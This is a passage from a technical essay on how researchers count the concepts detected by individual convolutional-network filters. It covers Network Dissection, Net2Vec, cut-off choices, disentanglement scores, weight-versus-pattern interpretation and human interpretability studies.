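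Some filters would have no concepts by chance alone. If each of 682 concepts were assigned at random to one of 256 equally good filters, about 18 filters would have none. In the third layer, which has 384 filters, the number would be about 65. In the first layer it would be practically zero, which fits the exception for segmentation. But in classification, many first-layer filters went unused even though there were 18.6 concepts per filter, so those filters seem to matter less for the task.

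A filter can also be a good detector that always comes second. The supplement lists 13 filters in the fifth layer that reach an IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts, and three of them do so for both dogs and cats:

| Filter | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 0.188 | 0.173 |
| 130 | 0.153 | 0.256 |
| 176 | 0.194 | 0.169 |

Filter 176 scores higher than filter 109 on dogs, and filter 130 scores higher than it on cats. If the order was the same on the training images, filter 109 was not credited with either animal, although its IoU for each is more than four times the usual cut-off of 0.04. Similarly, filter B4 in the invented table passes the threshold for grass, but B3 scores higher, so B4 is not the best filter for any concept.

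The labels may also not include the filter's pattern. Filter 248 responds to bicycles, steering wheels, paisley and labyrinths, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as firing on circular, swirly patterns with no obvious name. It happens to overlap with five Broden labels, but another filter with an equally consistent pattern might overlap with none and get a count of zero.

A filter with a count of zero may also be dead, so that it hardly ever responds to anything, or it may respond to noise. Adding dead filters to a layer lowers its average number of concepts per filter without making the layer easier to understand. Anyone who reports the average should therefore also report how many filters have a count of zero and, preferably, the average over the remaining filters.

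### Unique detectors

To count unique detectors, Bau and colleagues find the best concept for each filter, whereas Fong and Vedaldi find the best filter for each concept.

In layer A, the top labels are dog, cat, wheel and grass, so the layer has four unique detectors. In layer B they are dog, dog, grass and grass, so it has two. The three ways of counting give these results:

| Measure | Layer A | Layer B |
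|---|---|---|
| Concepts per filter, IoU above 0.04 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Concepts for which each filter is best | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| Unique detectors | 4 | 2 |

Layer B is ideal by the threshold count, with one concept for every filter, but layer A is ideal by the best-filter count. Layer A also has more unique detectors, because this number rises with the range of concepts a layer covers, and layer B covers only half of the concepts. All three results are correct because they measure different things. If a paper reports "concepts per filter" without giving the counting rule, the figure could be either of the first two counts.

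The meaning of "unique detectors" has changed between papers. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding a training penalty that makes filters less alike raised the number of unique detectors in the last stage of ResNet-34 from 346 to 365. But it defines the term as the number of filters with an IoU of at least 0.04, and doesn't mention removing duplicates. If 346 filters all detected sky, this definition would count 346 unique detectors, where Bau and colleagues would count one. The two counts are not interchangeable, but both are useful, and Bau and colleagues plot both for some networks.

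### Layers of different width

Bau and colleagues tested whether adding filters to a layer gives it more unique detectors. They removed the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, tripled its fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters, and connected the average of each filter's map directly to the network's prediction. After training on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the new network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one. Its fifth layer had many more unique detectors and more filters that passed the threshold.

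The two networks differ in more than width, since the standard AlexNet has fully connected layers and the wider network does not. Connecting filters directly to the prediction could by itself make them more specialised. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, adds a network whose second, third and fourth layers are also three times as wide. The number of unique detectors increased in those layers too, which makes width a likelier cause.

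Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 filters, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be limited in how many factors it can separate, or that recognising scenes may require only a limited number of distinct concepts. The label set may also contribute, because a filter that learns a concept missing from Broden's labels cannot add to the total.

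Width affects concepts per filter even more directly, because the average is inversely proportional to K when the number of filters per concept is fixed. With one filter per concept, the average for 682 concepts falls from 2.7 in a layer of 256 filters to 0.9 in a layer of 768, even if the added filters are useless. A wide layer will therefore tend to look better than a narrow one on both measures.

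The number of unique detectors favours layers with many filters, but dividing it by the number of filters creates the opposite bias. Zhou and colleagues report both measures for the last convolutional layer of several networks. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG has the highest ratio. ResNet-152 has 2,048 filters in that layer and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so its ratio could not exceed 0.58 even if every concept had a detector. VGG-16, with 512 filters, could reach 1. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain number because it better reflects how many kinds of concept a network covers. It is a reasonable measure of coverage, but it doesn't make a 256-filter layer comparable with a 2,048-filter one.

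### Graded shares

All these counts treat a filter as either in a concept or out of it. A weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01 both become 1. Fong and Vedaldi suggest a graded alternative, which is the filter's share of the concept's total weight:

share of filter k = |w_k| / ‖w‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in the vector. The earlier "dog" vector has weights of 0.9 for fur, 0.6 for snout and −1.2 for wheel. Their absolute values add up to 2.7, so the shares are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The wheel filter has the largest share because its activity is strong evidence against a dog. Whether to count it as part of the concept depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what switching off the filter would change should include it, but someone who wants to know what the filter detects should probably set negative weights to zero first.

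Each concept's shares add up to 1, so the shares of all C concepts add up to C, and the average total per filter is again C / K, whatever the vectors are. As with the best-filter count, this average is uninformative, but how the shares are spread across the filters can be informative.

Fong and Vedaldi also propose dividing a single filter's IoU for a concept by the IoU of the full learned vector. For example, a filter with an IoU of 0.10 would get a ratio of 0.4 if the vector has an IoU of 0.25. These ratios need not add up to 1, and a ratio exceeds 1 when the filter outperforms the vector.

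### Disentanglement and completeness

A share describes one entry in the table. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) provides two scores that can summarise a whole row or column without a cut-off. They were designed for models that learn to describe images with a few variables, tested on artificial images with known factors, such as colour and viewing angle. Replacing "variable" with "filter" and "factor" with "concept" gives graded versions of the two counts.

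The starting point is the importance of each filter for predicting each concept. For one filter, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide the filter's importance for each concept by its total importance over all concepts. The results, p₁ to p_C, add up to 1.
2. Compute the entropy, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C), using logarithms to base C. The entropy is 0 if all the importance belongs to one concept, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them.
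3. Subtract the entropy from 1. This is the filter's disentanglement score.

Completeness applies the same calculation to one concept across the filters, with logarithms to base K. It equals 1 if a single filter carries the concept and 0 if all filters contribute equally. Disentanglement is a graded version of counting the concepts per filter, and completeness is a graded version of counting the filters per concept.

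Suppose a filter has weights of 1.4 for dog, 0.2 for cat, −0.2 for car and 0.2 for grass. The absolute values add up to 2, so the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A plain count gives four concepts, the same as for a filter with four equal shares. With natural logarithms the entropy is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94

Raising e to this power gives about 2.6, which is the effective number of concepts. The filter's importance is as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 2.6 concepts. Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a habitat where a few species are common and the rest are rare.

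The effective number is easier to compare between studies than the disentanglement score. If the four concepts are the only ones tested, the filter in the example has a disentanglement score of 0.32. If the researcher tests 682 concepts and the other 678 weights are zero, the score rises to 0.86, because the base of the logarithm has changed. The effective number is 2.6 in both cases.

Many tiny weights can still raise the count. Suppose "dog" has half of a filter's importance and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 681 Broden concepts, perhaps because gradient descent left a little weight on each. The effective number of concepts is 52. A graded count removes the need for a cut-off, but a researcher still has to decide whether small weights mean anything.

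The weights must also be on the same scale to be comparable. Eastwood and Williams rescale variables and factors to have the same variance before fitting a linear model with an L1 penalty, and use the absolute weights as importances. Net2Vec's segmentation vectors partly meet this condition, since every filter's thresholded map is active at 0.5 per cent of positions. But the overall size of a segmentation vector is arbitrary, because doubling every weight leaves the detector's decisions unchanged. Doing so would still double that concept's influence on every column. Converting each row to shares first removes this problem. The classification vectors need more correction, because they use raw activations, which are larger for some filters than for others.

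A layer's overall disentanglement score is the average of its filters' scores, weighted by each filter's total importance. A dead filter has almost no importance, so it barely affects the average. This avoids the problem that zeros cause in the plain count.

The choice of predictor also affects the scores. Eastwood and Williams compared four models that each described pictures of a teapot with ten variables. The true factors were two viewing angles and three colour values. They computed importances with the linear model and with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For a variational autoencoder, a type of image-generating network, disentanglement was 0.67 with the linear model and 0.86 with the forests. For a variant called β-VAE, it was 0.66 and 0.90, so the ranking of the two networks reversed.

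Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on artificial codes that they had built with a known relation to the true factors. The disentanglement score stayed perfect even when the code had lost nine of ten factors. Layer B shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since its filters look tidy partly because cats and wheels are missing. The score also fell when the factors were correlated, even if each variable tracked only one of them. Many Broden concepts are correlated, as dogs are with fur and legs. When a code had more variables than factors, the score was too high for mixed codes and too low for cleanly separated ones, so differences in width distort this score too. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the framework, adds the size of the code as a separate measure to report alongside the others.

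The two scores can differ widely. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports both for sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, the column score, was high, so most features were informative about only one of the four concepts. Completeness, the row score, was low, and a probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

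The formula for the averages accounts for some of this gap. Four concepts with ten features each fill only about 40 places in the table, and an autoencoder has far more features than that, so each concept can easily have its own. AlexNet's fifth layer has 682 concepts and only 256 filters, so some concepts must share a filter. The surplus of features does not fully explain the gap, however, because the language models' original neurons also far outnumber 40, and Mueller and colleagues found that they did not score high on disentanglement. The test also covers only four labelled concepts, so it cannot detect a feature that mixes tense with anything outside that list.

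## Choices that change the count

The same filter can detect one concept or five, depending on where a researcher sets the cut-off. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer that reach an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts. The table shows how many concepts these filters detect at higher cut-offs, based on their scores on new images.

| Filter | Concepts, from highest IoU to lowest | Above 0.15 | Above 0.16 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
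|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | polka-dotted, honeycombed, dotted, chequered, perforated, studded | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | elephant, horse, cow | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | swimming pool, aquarium, pool table | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 55 | tunnel, washer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 66 | sheep, horse, cow | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 109 | dog, cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | silver screen, tvmonitor, screen, monitor | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
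| 114 | dotted, polka-dotted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 130 | cat, dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 176 | sheep, dog, cat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 206 | viaduct, aqueduct | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 248 | labyrinth, swirly, bicycle, steering wheel, paisley | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 255 | striped, banded, zigzagged | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 34 | 19 | 7 |

Filter 248 scores 0.28 for labyrinths, 0.18 for both swirly patterns and bicycles, 0.153 for steering wheels and 0.151 for paisley. It therefore detects five concepts at a cut-off of 0.15, three at 0.16 and one at 0.20. All 13 filters that Fong and Vedaldi picked detect several concepts at 0.15, but only four do at 0.20, and only filter 15 does at 0.30. They picked these filters for having several high scores, so the average of 3.1 concepts at 0.15 does not describe the whole layer.

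Counts at lower cut-offs are just as sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Filter 1 in the same layer is the best filter for 22 concepts, of which 12 pass at 0.03, six at 0.04 and one at 0.15.

The IoU depends on another cut-off, the activation level above which a filter marks a pixel. Network Dissection lets each filter mark only 0.5 per cent of the pixels, so the IoU for a concept that covers a larger share q of the dataset can't exceed 0.005 / q. For a concept that covers 20 per cent of the pixels, the limit is 0.025, so no filter can count as its detector if the IoU threshold is 0.04. If each filter marked 5 per cent of the pixels, the limit would be 0.25. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out that it is hard to find one activation level that works well for all units. They set aside 5 per cent of the units and used them to choose a level for each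 scoring rule.

### The list of concepts

Filter 15 has the highest count in the table, but its six concepts all describe one kind of pattern, a surface covered with small repeated shapes. Filter 206 has two concepts because Broden has separate labels for aqueducts and viaducts, which look similar. Filter 111 has four labels for screens, with "monitor" and "tvmonitor" counted separately.

Filter 66 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, but Broden has a label only for torsos in general. Adding a more specific label would probably give the filter a better name, but it would also raise its concept count from three to four, because the existing three concepts would still pass the cut-off.

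Leaving out a whole category can matter more. Fong and Vedaldi write that they left textures out of their segmentation experiments, yet 13 of the 40 filter-concept pairs in the table involve textures. They do not explain the discrepancy. Without textures, filter 15's count would fall from the highest in the table to zero.

The texture scores may also not be comparable with the others. If a label covers the whole image, and the score uses only images with that label, the filter can't mark a wrong pixel. The IoU is then the share of the image that the filter marks. Filter 15's score of 0.47 for polka dots would mean it marks 47 per cent of the pixels in polka-dotted images. That is a strong association, since the filter marks only 0.5 per cent of pixels overall, but it is not evidence that the filter can outline anything.

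Finer labels often raise the count, but this depends on which images the score includes. Suppose horses cover 400 pixels and a filter marks 150 pixels, with 60 on horses, 10 elsewhere in images of horses and 80 in images without horses. A researcher then replaces the label "horse" with ten breed labels, each with a tenth of the horse pixels and a tenth of the marked pixels in horse images.

| Images in the score | IoU for "horse" | IoU for each breed | Count at 0.04, before and after |
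|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 60 / 490 = 0.12 | 6 / 184 = 0.03 | 1, then 0 |
| Only images with the concept | 60 / 410 = 0.15 | 6 / 41 = 0.15 | 1, then 10 |

When scores are computed over the whole dataset, as in Network Dissection, the filter's marks on other breeds lower its score for each breed, so it no longer counts as a detector of anything. Net2Vec's rule excludes those marks, and the filter goes from one concept to ten, although the filter itself has not changed.

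Merging labels requires judgement too. Filter 32 detects swimming pools, aquariums and pool tables. These seemingly unrelated concepts probably share a blue or green colour, since a single filter in AlexNet's first layer, where colours and textures dominate, is the best in that layer for all three. Researchers could count either one concept or three for filter 32, depending on whether they accept this explanation, unless they all use a measure of how related the concepts are.

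### Labels that combine concepts

Mu and Andreas tried to describe such filters more fully in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). Their method builds on Network Dissection but searches for a logical formula instead of a single label, according to *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023). It could give filter 66 the formula "horse or sheep or cow" and a filter for flying birds the formula "bird and sky".

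These formulas make it less clear what to count. Filter 66 has one formula with three labels, so it could count as one concept or three. Counting labels makes some sense when "or" joins them, because each label adds something the filter responds to. It makes no sense for "and", because "bird and sky" is narrower than "bird", so a longer "and" formula describes a more selective filter.

The "or" formulas can also grow easily. Oikarinen and colleagues list IoU as the score that both Mu and Andreas and a later extension by La Rosa and colleagues use. Adding a label that doesn't overlap with the others raises the formula's IoU whenever

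(marked pixels that the new label covers) / (unmarked pixels that it covers) > current IoU

If the current IoU is 0.05, the filter has to mark only 1 in 21 of the new label's pixels. A filter that matches its formula poorly can therefore end up with many labels, and how many depends partly on the maximum formula length the researcher sets.

### Weights on filters that do not carry the concept

Counting concepts per filter from concept vectors relies on the assumption that a filter with a non-zero weight helps represent the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) why this can be wrong. Their argument, which applies equally to filters, is about brain recordings, where researchers train linear detectors on many measurement channels and often read the weights as a map of the brain activity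 involved.

Suppose two filters have these activities:

filter 1 = signal + noise

filter 2 = noise

The signal is the presence of a dog, and the noise is whatever else affects both filters, such as grass. Signal and noise are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best dog detector has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting filter 2 from filter 1 leaves only the signal. The weights have equal magnitude, so a count based on them includes "dog" among filter 2's concepts, even though filter 2 does not respond to dogs.

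To find out which filters carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the filters' activities. Here filter 1 has a variance of 2, filter 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

entry for filter 1 = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

entry for filter 2 = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

They call the result, (1, 0), the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one filter's activity and the detector's output. (Papers on this topic often call the weight vector a "filter", which has nothing to do with the filters of a convolutional network.)

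Setting negative weights to zero would fix this example, but not another in the same paper. There, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated so that the best weights are (1, 2). Channel 2 is irrelevant, yet it gets a positive weight twice as large as channel 1's. On its own, channel 2 has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but including it raises the detector's correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives (0.42, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2.

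Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which they knew which channels carried the signal. The table shows how well the weights of three detectors correlated with the true pattern.

| Detector | Correlation of weights with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |

The patterns calculated from the same detectors reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the detectors consistently put large weights on a region with no signal across the datasets, so repeating the training would not reveal this kind of error. Sparsity doesn't prevent it either, since a sparse weight vector can have a pattern that covers many channels, and a dense one can have a pattern with a single channel. The weights are proportional to the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which seems unlikely in a layer with three filters for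 cats and dogs.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same problem in image classifiers. In one experiment they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and took the difference in activations with and without it as the true direction of the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The largest entries of the pattern belonged to filters that responded to the timestamp, while some of the largest weights belonged to filters that responded to other things. The weights were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, which is what the training optimises, but the pattern is the better choice for counting concepts per filter.

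The difference also matters when deleting a concept from a layer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that removing the pattern's direction from the activations leaves no information about the concept that a linear detector can use. Removing the direction of the weights leaves some. In the two-filter example, removing the weight direction (1, −1) leaves both filters with half the signal plus the noise, so a new detector could still find dogs to some extent. Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves only the noise.

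With patterns, the count still depends on a cut-off chosen by the researcher, because covariances estimated from real images are almost never exactly zero. A significance test would make the count depend on the number of images, since smaller covariances become significant as more images are added. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also notes that pattern-based vectors can become entangled through correlations in the training data. A grass filter could therefore still get an entry for "cow" because the two concepts occur together.

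Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a detector fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each filter's activity and the label. A researcher can compute this covariance for one filter at a time, without training a detector. A count based on these patterns is therefore another way of scoring single filters, with covariance in place of IoU.

### Near-duplicate filters

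An L1 penalty causes a separate problem when two filters carry nearly the same information. Suppose two filters have identical activities and the best dog detector gives them a total weight of 0.7. The weights (0.7, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0.35, 0.35) all produce the same output and the same penalty, so training doesn't favor any of them. If the filters are only nearly identical, the split depends on chance details of the training images, and often one filter gets the whole weight and the other gets zero. A different sample of images can reverse which filter gets the weight.

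When "dog" moves from one filter in a pair to the other between runs, the average number of concepts per filter hardly changes. But claim (b) is about particular filters, and their counts do change. Filters 109 and 176 in AlexNet's fifth layer might be such a pair, since they have nearly the same scores for both dogs and cats. Similar scores don't prove that two filters are active in the same places, so a researcher would have to compare their maps.

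Penalizing the squares of the weights avoids the arbitrary choice. The penalty is 0.49 for weights of (0.7, 0) but only 0.245 for (0.35, 0.35), so the two filters get equal weights. This penalty doesn't produce zeros, though, and keeping only the largest weights afterwards puts duplicate filters at a disadvantage. A third filter with a weight of 0.5 would rank above both, even though together they contribute more to the detector.

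Pahde and colleagues also report that classifier weights are sensitive to the strength of the penalty and to the random seed, especially with few examples. This is a concern for Broden, where many concepts have only a few dozen images. One remedy is to fit each vector many times on resampled images and record how often each filter gets a non-zero weight. If filter 109 is part of the "dog" vector in 55 of 100 runs, "dog" adds 0.55 to the filter's count.

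### Tests of the scoring rules

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 rules for scoring how well a concept describes a unit. They took the correct or best available concept for each unit and either removed half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added random labels until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, so a rule passed only if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of units in each test.

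IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve all passed. A very common rule, which calculates the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that show the concept, failed because this share never fell when the extra labels were added. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets. Among six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), it is active for the dogs and the cat.

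| Label | Share of active images with the label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The share of active images can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", while IoU gives "pet" the highest score. But the number of concepts counted from the same IoU column falls from four at a cut-off of 0.3 to two at 0.6 and one at 0.7. The two tests check whether a rule ranks the right label above a worse one. A rule can pass both and still inflate the count when some labels in the list include others.

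A second experiment is more relevant to counting. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose concept they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and scored every unit against every concept. They measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones (1 is perfect). Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and IoU 0.81. A single cut-off for a whole layer works only if correct pairs rank above incorrect ones across all its units, so correlation may be a better basis for counting than IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU does worse because it reduces activations to ones and zeros. But each unit in this experiment had only one correct concept, so the result does not show how well any of the rules would count a polysemantic unit's concepts.

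The images used for scoring can also change the result. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise, too faint to see, to Broden's images and ran Network Dissection again on a VGG16 network trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, about 6 per cent of filters got a different label when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), and about 18 per cent did at 0.05. In a layer near the middle of the network, fewer than 1 per cent changed even at 0.05. The figure of up to 28 per cent in the paper's abstract, for noise of 0.02, is for MILAN, a method that writes a free-text description of each unit.

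Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues changed the labels of 96 per cent of the filters they tested in the last layer by altering fewer than 10 per cent of the images, and no pixel value by more than 4/255. One filter's label changed from bus to bed. A developer who supplies the images for an audit could therefore choose the labels the auditor gets.

Srivastava and colleagues recorded changes in each filter's top label, not in the number of concepts per filter. The changes probably occurred mostly in filters where another concept scored almost as high as the top one, because faint noise cannot reverse a large difference. Noise should move scores across a nearby cut-off just as easily, and in Fong and Vedaldi's list more than half of the scores above 0.15 are below 0.20.

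### What to report with a count

A reader needs to know the list of concepts, both cut-offs, and the rule that links filters to concepts, including which images the score uses. For filter 248, a full statement might be, "five Broden concepts at an IoU above 0.15, three above 0.16 and one above 0.20, with textures included, the top 0.5 per cent of activations marked, and scores computed on new images that contain the concept". For counts based on concept vectors, the rule includes the type and strength of the penalty, and whether the count uses weights or patterns. Reporting several cut-offs lets readers check whether one network has a lower count than another at every cut-off or only at one.

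The count also needs a baseline, because some filters will match some concepts by chance. With 682 concepts, a false match rate of one in a thousand adds about 0.7 concepts to the average filter. A researcher can estimate the real rate by giving each image the labels of another image and counting again. Each image's labels should be moved as a whole, because labels and activations both come in patches, and scattering the labels pixel by pixel would make large accidental overlaps too rare.

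Repeating the count with shuffled labels also shows when a rule has fixed the result in advance. For instance, if every concept vector keeps the same number of filters, the average number of concepts per filter is exactly the same with shuffled labels as with real ones.

An untrained network is a useful second baseline. Its filters have random weights but can still respond to colours and edges, which may be enough to match some labels. In the trained AlexNet, for example, a first-layer filter reaches an IoU of 0.25 for aquariums and 0.21 for swimming pools, probably by responding to their colour. Subtracting the untrained network's count from the trained network's gives a rough idea of how much of the latter comes from learning.

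The report should also give the variation over runs when the researcher refits the concept vectors and, if possible, when they retrain the network. Refitting leaves the filters unchanged, so the researcher can compare each filter's count from one run to the next. Retraining from a new random start produces different filters in a different order, so filter 248 in one network has no particular relation to filter 248 in another. The researcher can therefore compare only the distribution of counts across retrained networks.

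## Whether a low count means that people understand the filter

A count of concepts per filter describes how well a filter matches a set of labels, and researchers can compute it without anyone looking at the filter's images. Claim (b), however, is that people find filters with low counts easier to interpret. Researchers have tested how well people understand filters by asking them to judge a label, to predict which images activate the filter, or to say how many themes they see in its images. None of these studies compares people's performance with the number of concepts per filter, so the evidence for claim (b) is indirect.

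### Judging a label

Bau and colleagues asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check Network Dissection's labels for filters in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each filter, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were Network Dissection's labels, and others were descriptions people had written for an earlier study.

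A filter counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with the description a person had written. For these filters only, the last two columns of the table show how often a second group of raters accepted the same description and how often raters accepted the automatic label.

| Layer | Interpretable filters | Share of the layer | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
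| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

(This version of AlexNet has more filters in some layers than the one Fong and Vedaldi used.)

The 71 per cent in the fifth layer should be compared with 91 per cent, because raters did not always accept even the human descriptions. But the 71 per cent is of 194 filters, which gives about 138, or 54 per cent of the whole layer. The equivalent figure for the first layer is about 21 of 96 filters, or 22 per cent. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the patterns that people could describe in that layer. One filter in the fourth layer got the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". People can therefore understand a filter that has a poor label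 or a count of zero.

The test provides little evidence about filters with several concepts. A phrase had to describe only most of the patches, so a filter with nine patches of dogs and six of trucks could pass as a dog detector. Raters might well also accept "farm animals" for filter 66, which has three Broden concepts.

### Images that make a filter look clear

The raters saw only the images that activated each filter most. Fong and Vedaldi object that such images favour easy cases and may not show how the filter usually behaves. They cite the many images on which a concept's best filter has an IoU of zero. For example, a rater who sees only 15 dog pictures that strongly activate a filter can't tell how many other dogs the filter missed.

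They address this by choosing examples from the whole range of scores. They sorted the images of a concept by IoU, left out the zeros, and took one image from each tenth of the remaining range. They did this for "dog" and "airplane", using both the best single filter and a learned combination of filters. The combination marked sensible regions in most of the examples, including those from the lowest tenth. The single filter marked sensible regions only in the higher tenths.

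Fong and Vedaldi made this comparison by judging the pictures themselves, without independent raters. Leaving out the zeros also makes the single filter look better, because it has many of them. Every example contains the chosen concept, so the method shows how reliably a filter detects dogs, for instance, but not what else activates it. To find unrelated concepts, a researcher would have to sample images across the filter's range of activation, regardless of what they show.

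### Predicting what a unit responds to

Asking people to predict how a unit responds is a stricter test than asking them to judge a label, because their predictions can be wrong. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a prediction task devised by Borowski and colleagues in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and try to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Someone guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

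They tested 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, with little difference between networks. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Computer-generated images that maximise a unit's activation helped participants less than real photographs did.

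The good scores depended on extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme new images, starting with the 99th percentile of each unit's activation. Even this small change made performance drop sharply. With computer-generated reference images, it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy. These results from human participants support Fong and Vedaldi's objection.

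Participants could also do well on a unit with two unrelated concepts. Suppose the strongly activating images show five dogs and four trucks, and the new images show a truck and a lake. The participant can pick the truck without knowing whether dogs and trucks have anything in common. The test measures how predictable a unit is, and a unit can be predictable without having a single meaning.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested an idea close to claim (b). They found no meaningful relation between how few images a unit is active on and how easy it is to understand, although they had expected rarely active units to be easier because such units might respond to one very particular feature. A rarely active filter could still have several concepts if it responded to a few images each of violins, igloos and forklifts, but the result weakens one reason to expect selective units to be easier to understand.

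### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new image they compute

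d = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ((d for the strongly activating new image − d for the weakly activating one) / 0.16)

The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials. The printed formula multiplies the difference between the two values of d by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so that difference cannot exceed 4, and multiplying would limit the score to 0.65. The paper reports scores of 0.99, so the actual calculation probably divides by 0.16.

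The score correlated at 0.80 with people's results on individual units. Because each human result comes from only about 30 responses, chance variation would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

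The formula suggests how the number of themes might affect people's performance. Suppose two images on the same theme have a similarity of 0.6 and any other two have a similarity of 0.2. If the strongly activating images all share one theme, p is 0.92. It falls to 0.78 for two equally common themes and to 0.62 for five. This supports a version of claim (b) in which only themes that look different count, but the six dotted textures of filter 15 might then count as one theme because they look alike.

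Most of the data needed to test claim (b) directly already exist. The 2023 study's responses are public, and many of the units are channels of convolutional networks. A researcher could run Network Dissection on the same units, count their concepts at several cut-offs, and check whether people did worse on units with higher counts. The Machine Interpretability Score would extend the comparison to every filter in those networks.

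### Pointing and describing

The two-choice task has a flaw that would also affect such a comparison. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could apparently rule out the wrong answer by working out what the unit does not respond to.

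The new baselines reverse the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 is about 26. A unit's raw score therefore depends partly on how recognisable its weakest images are, which is unrelated to the number of concepts it detects.

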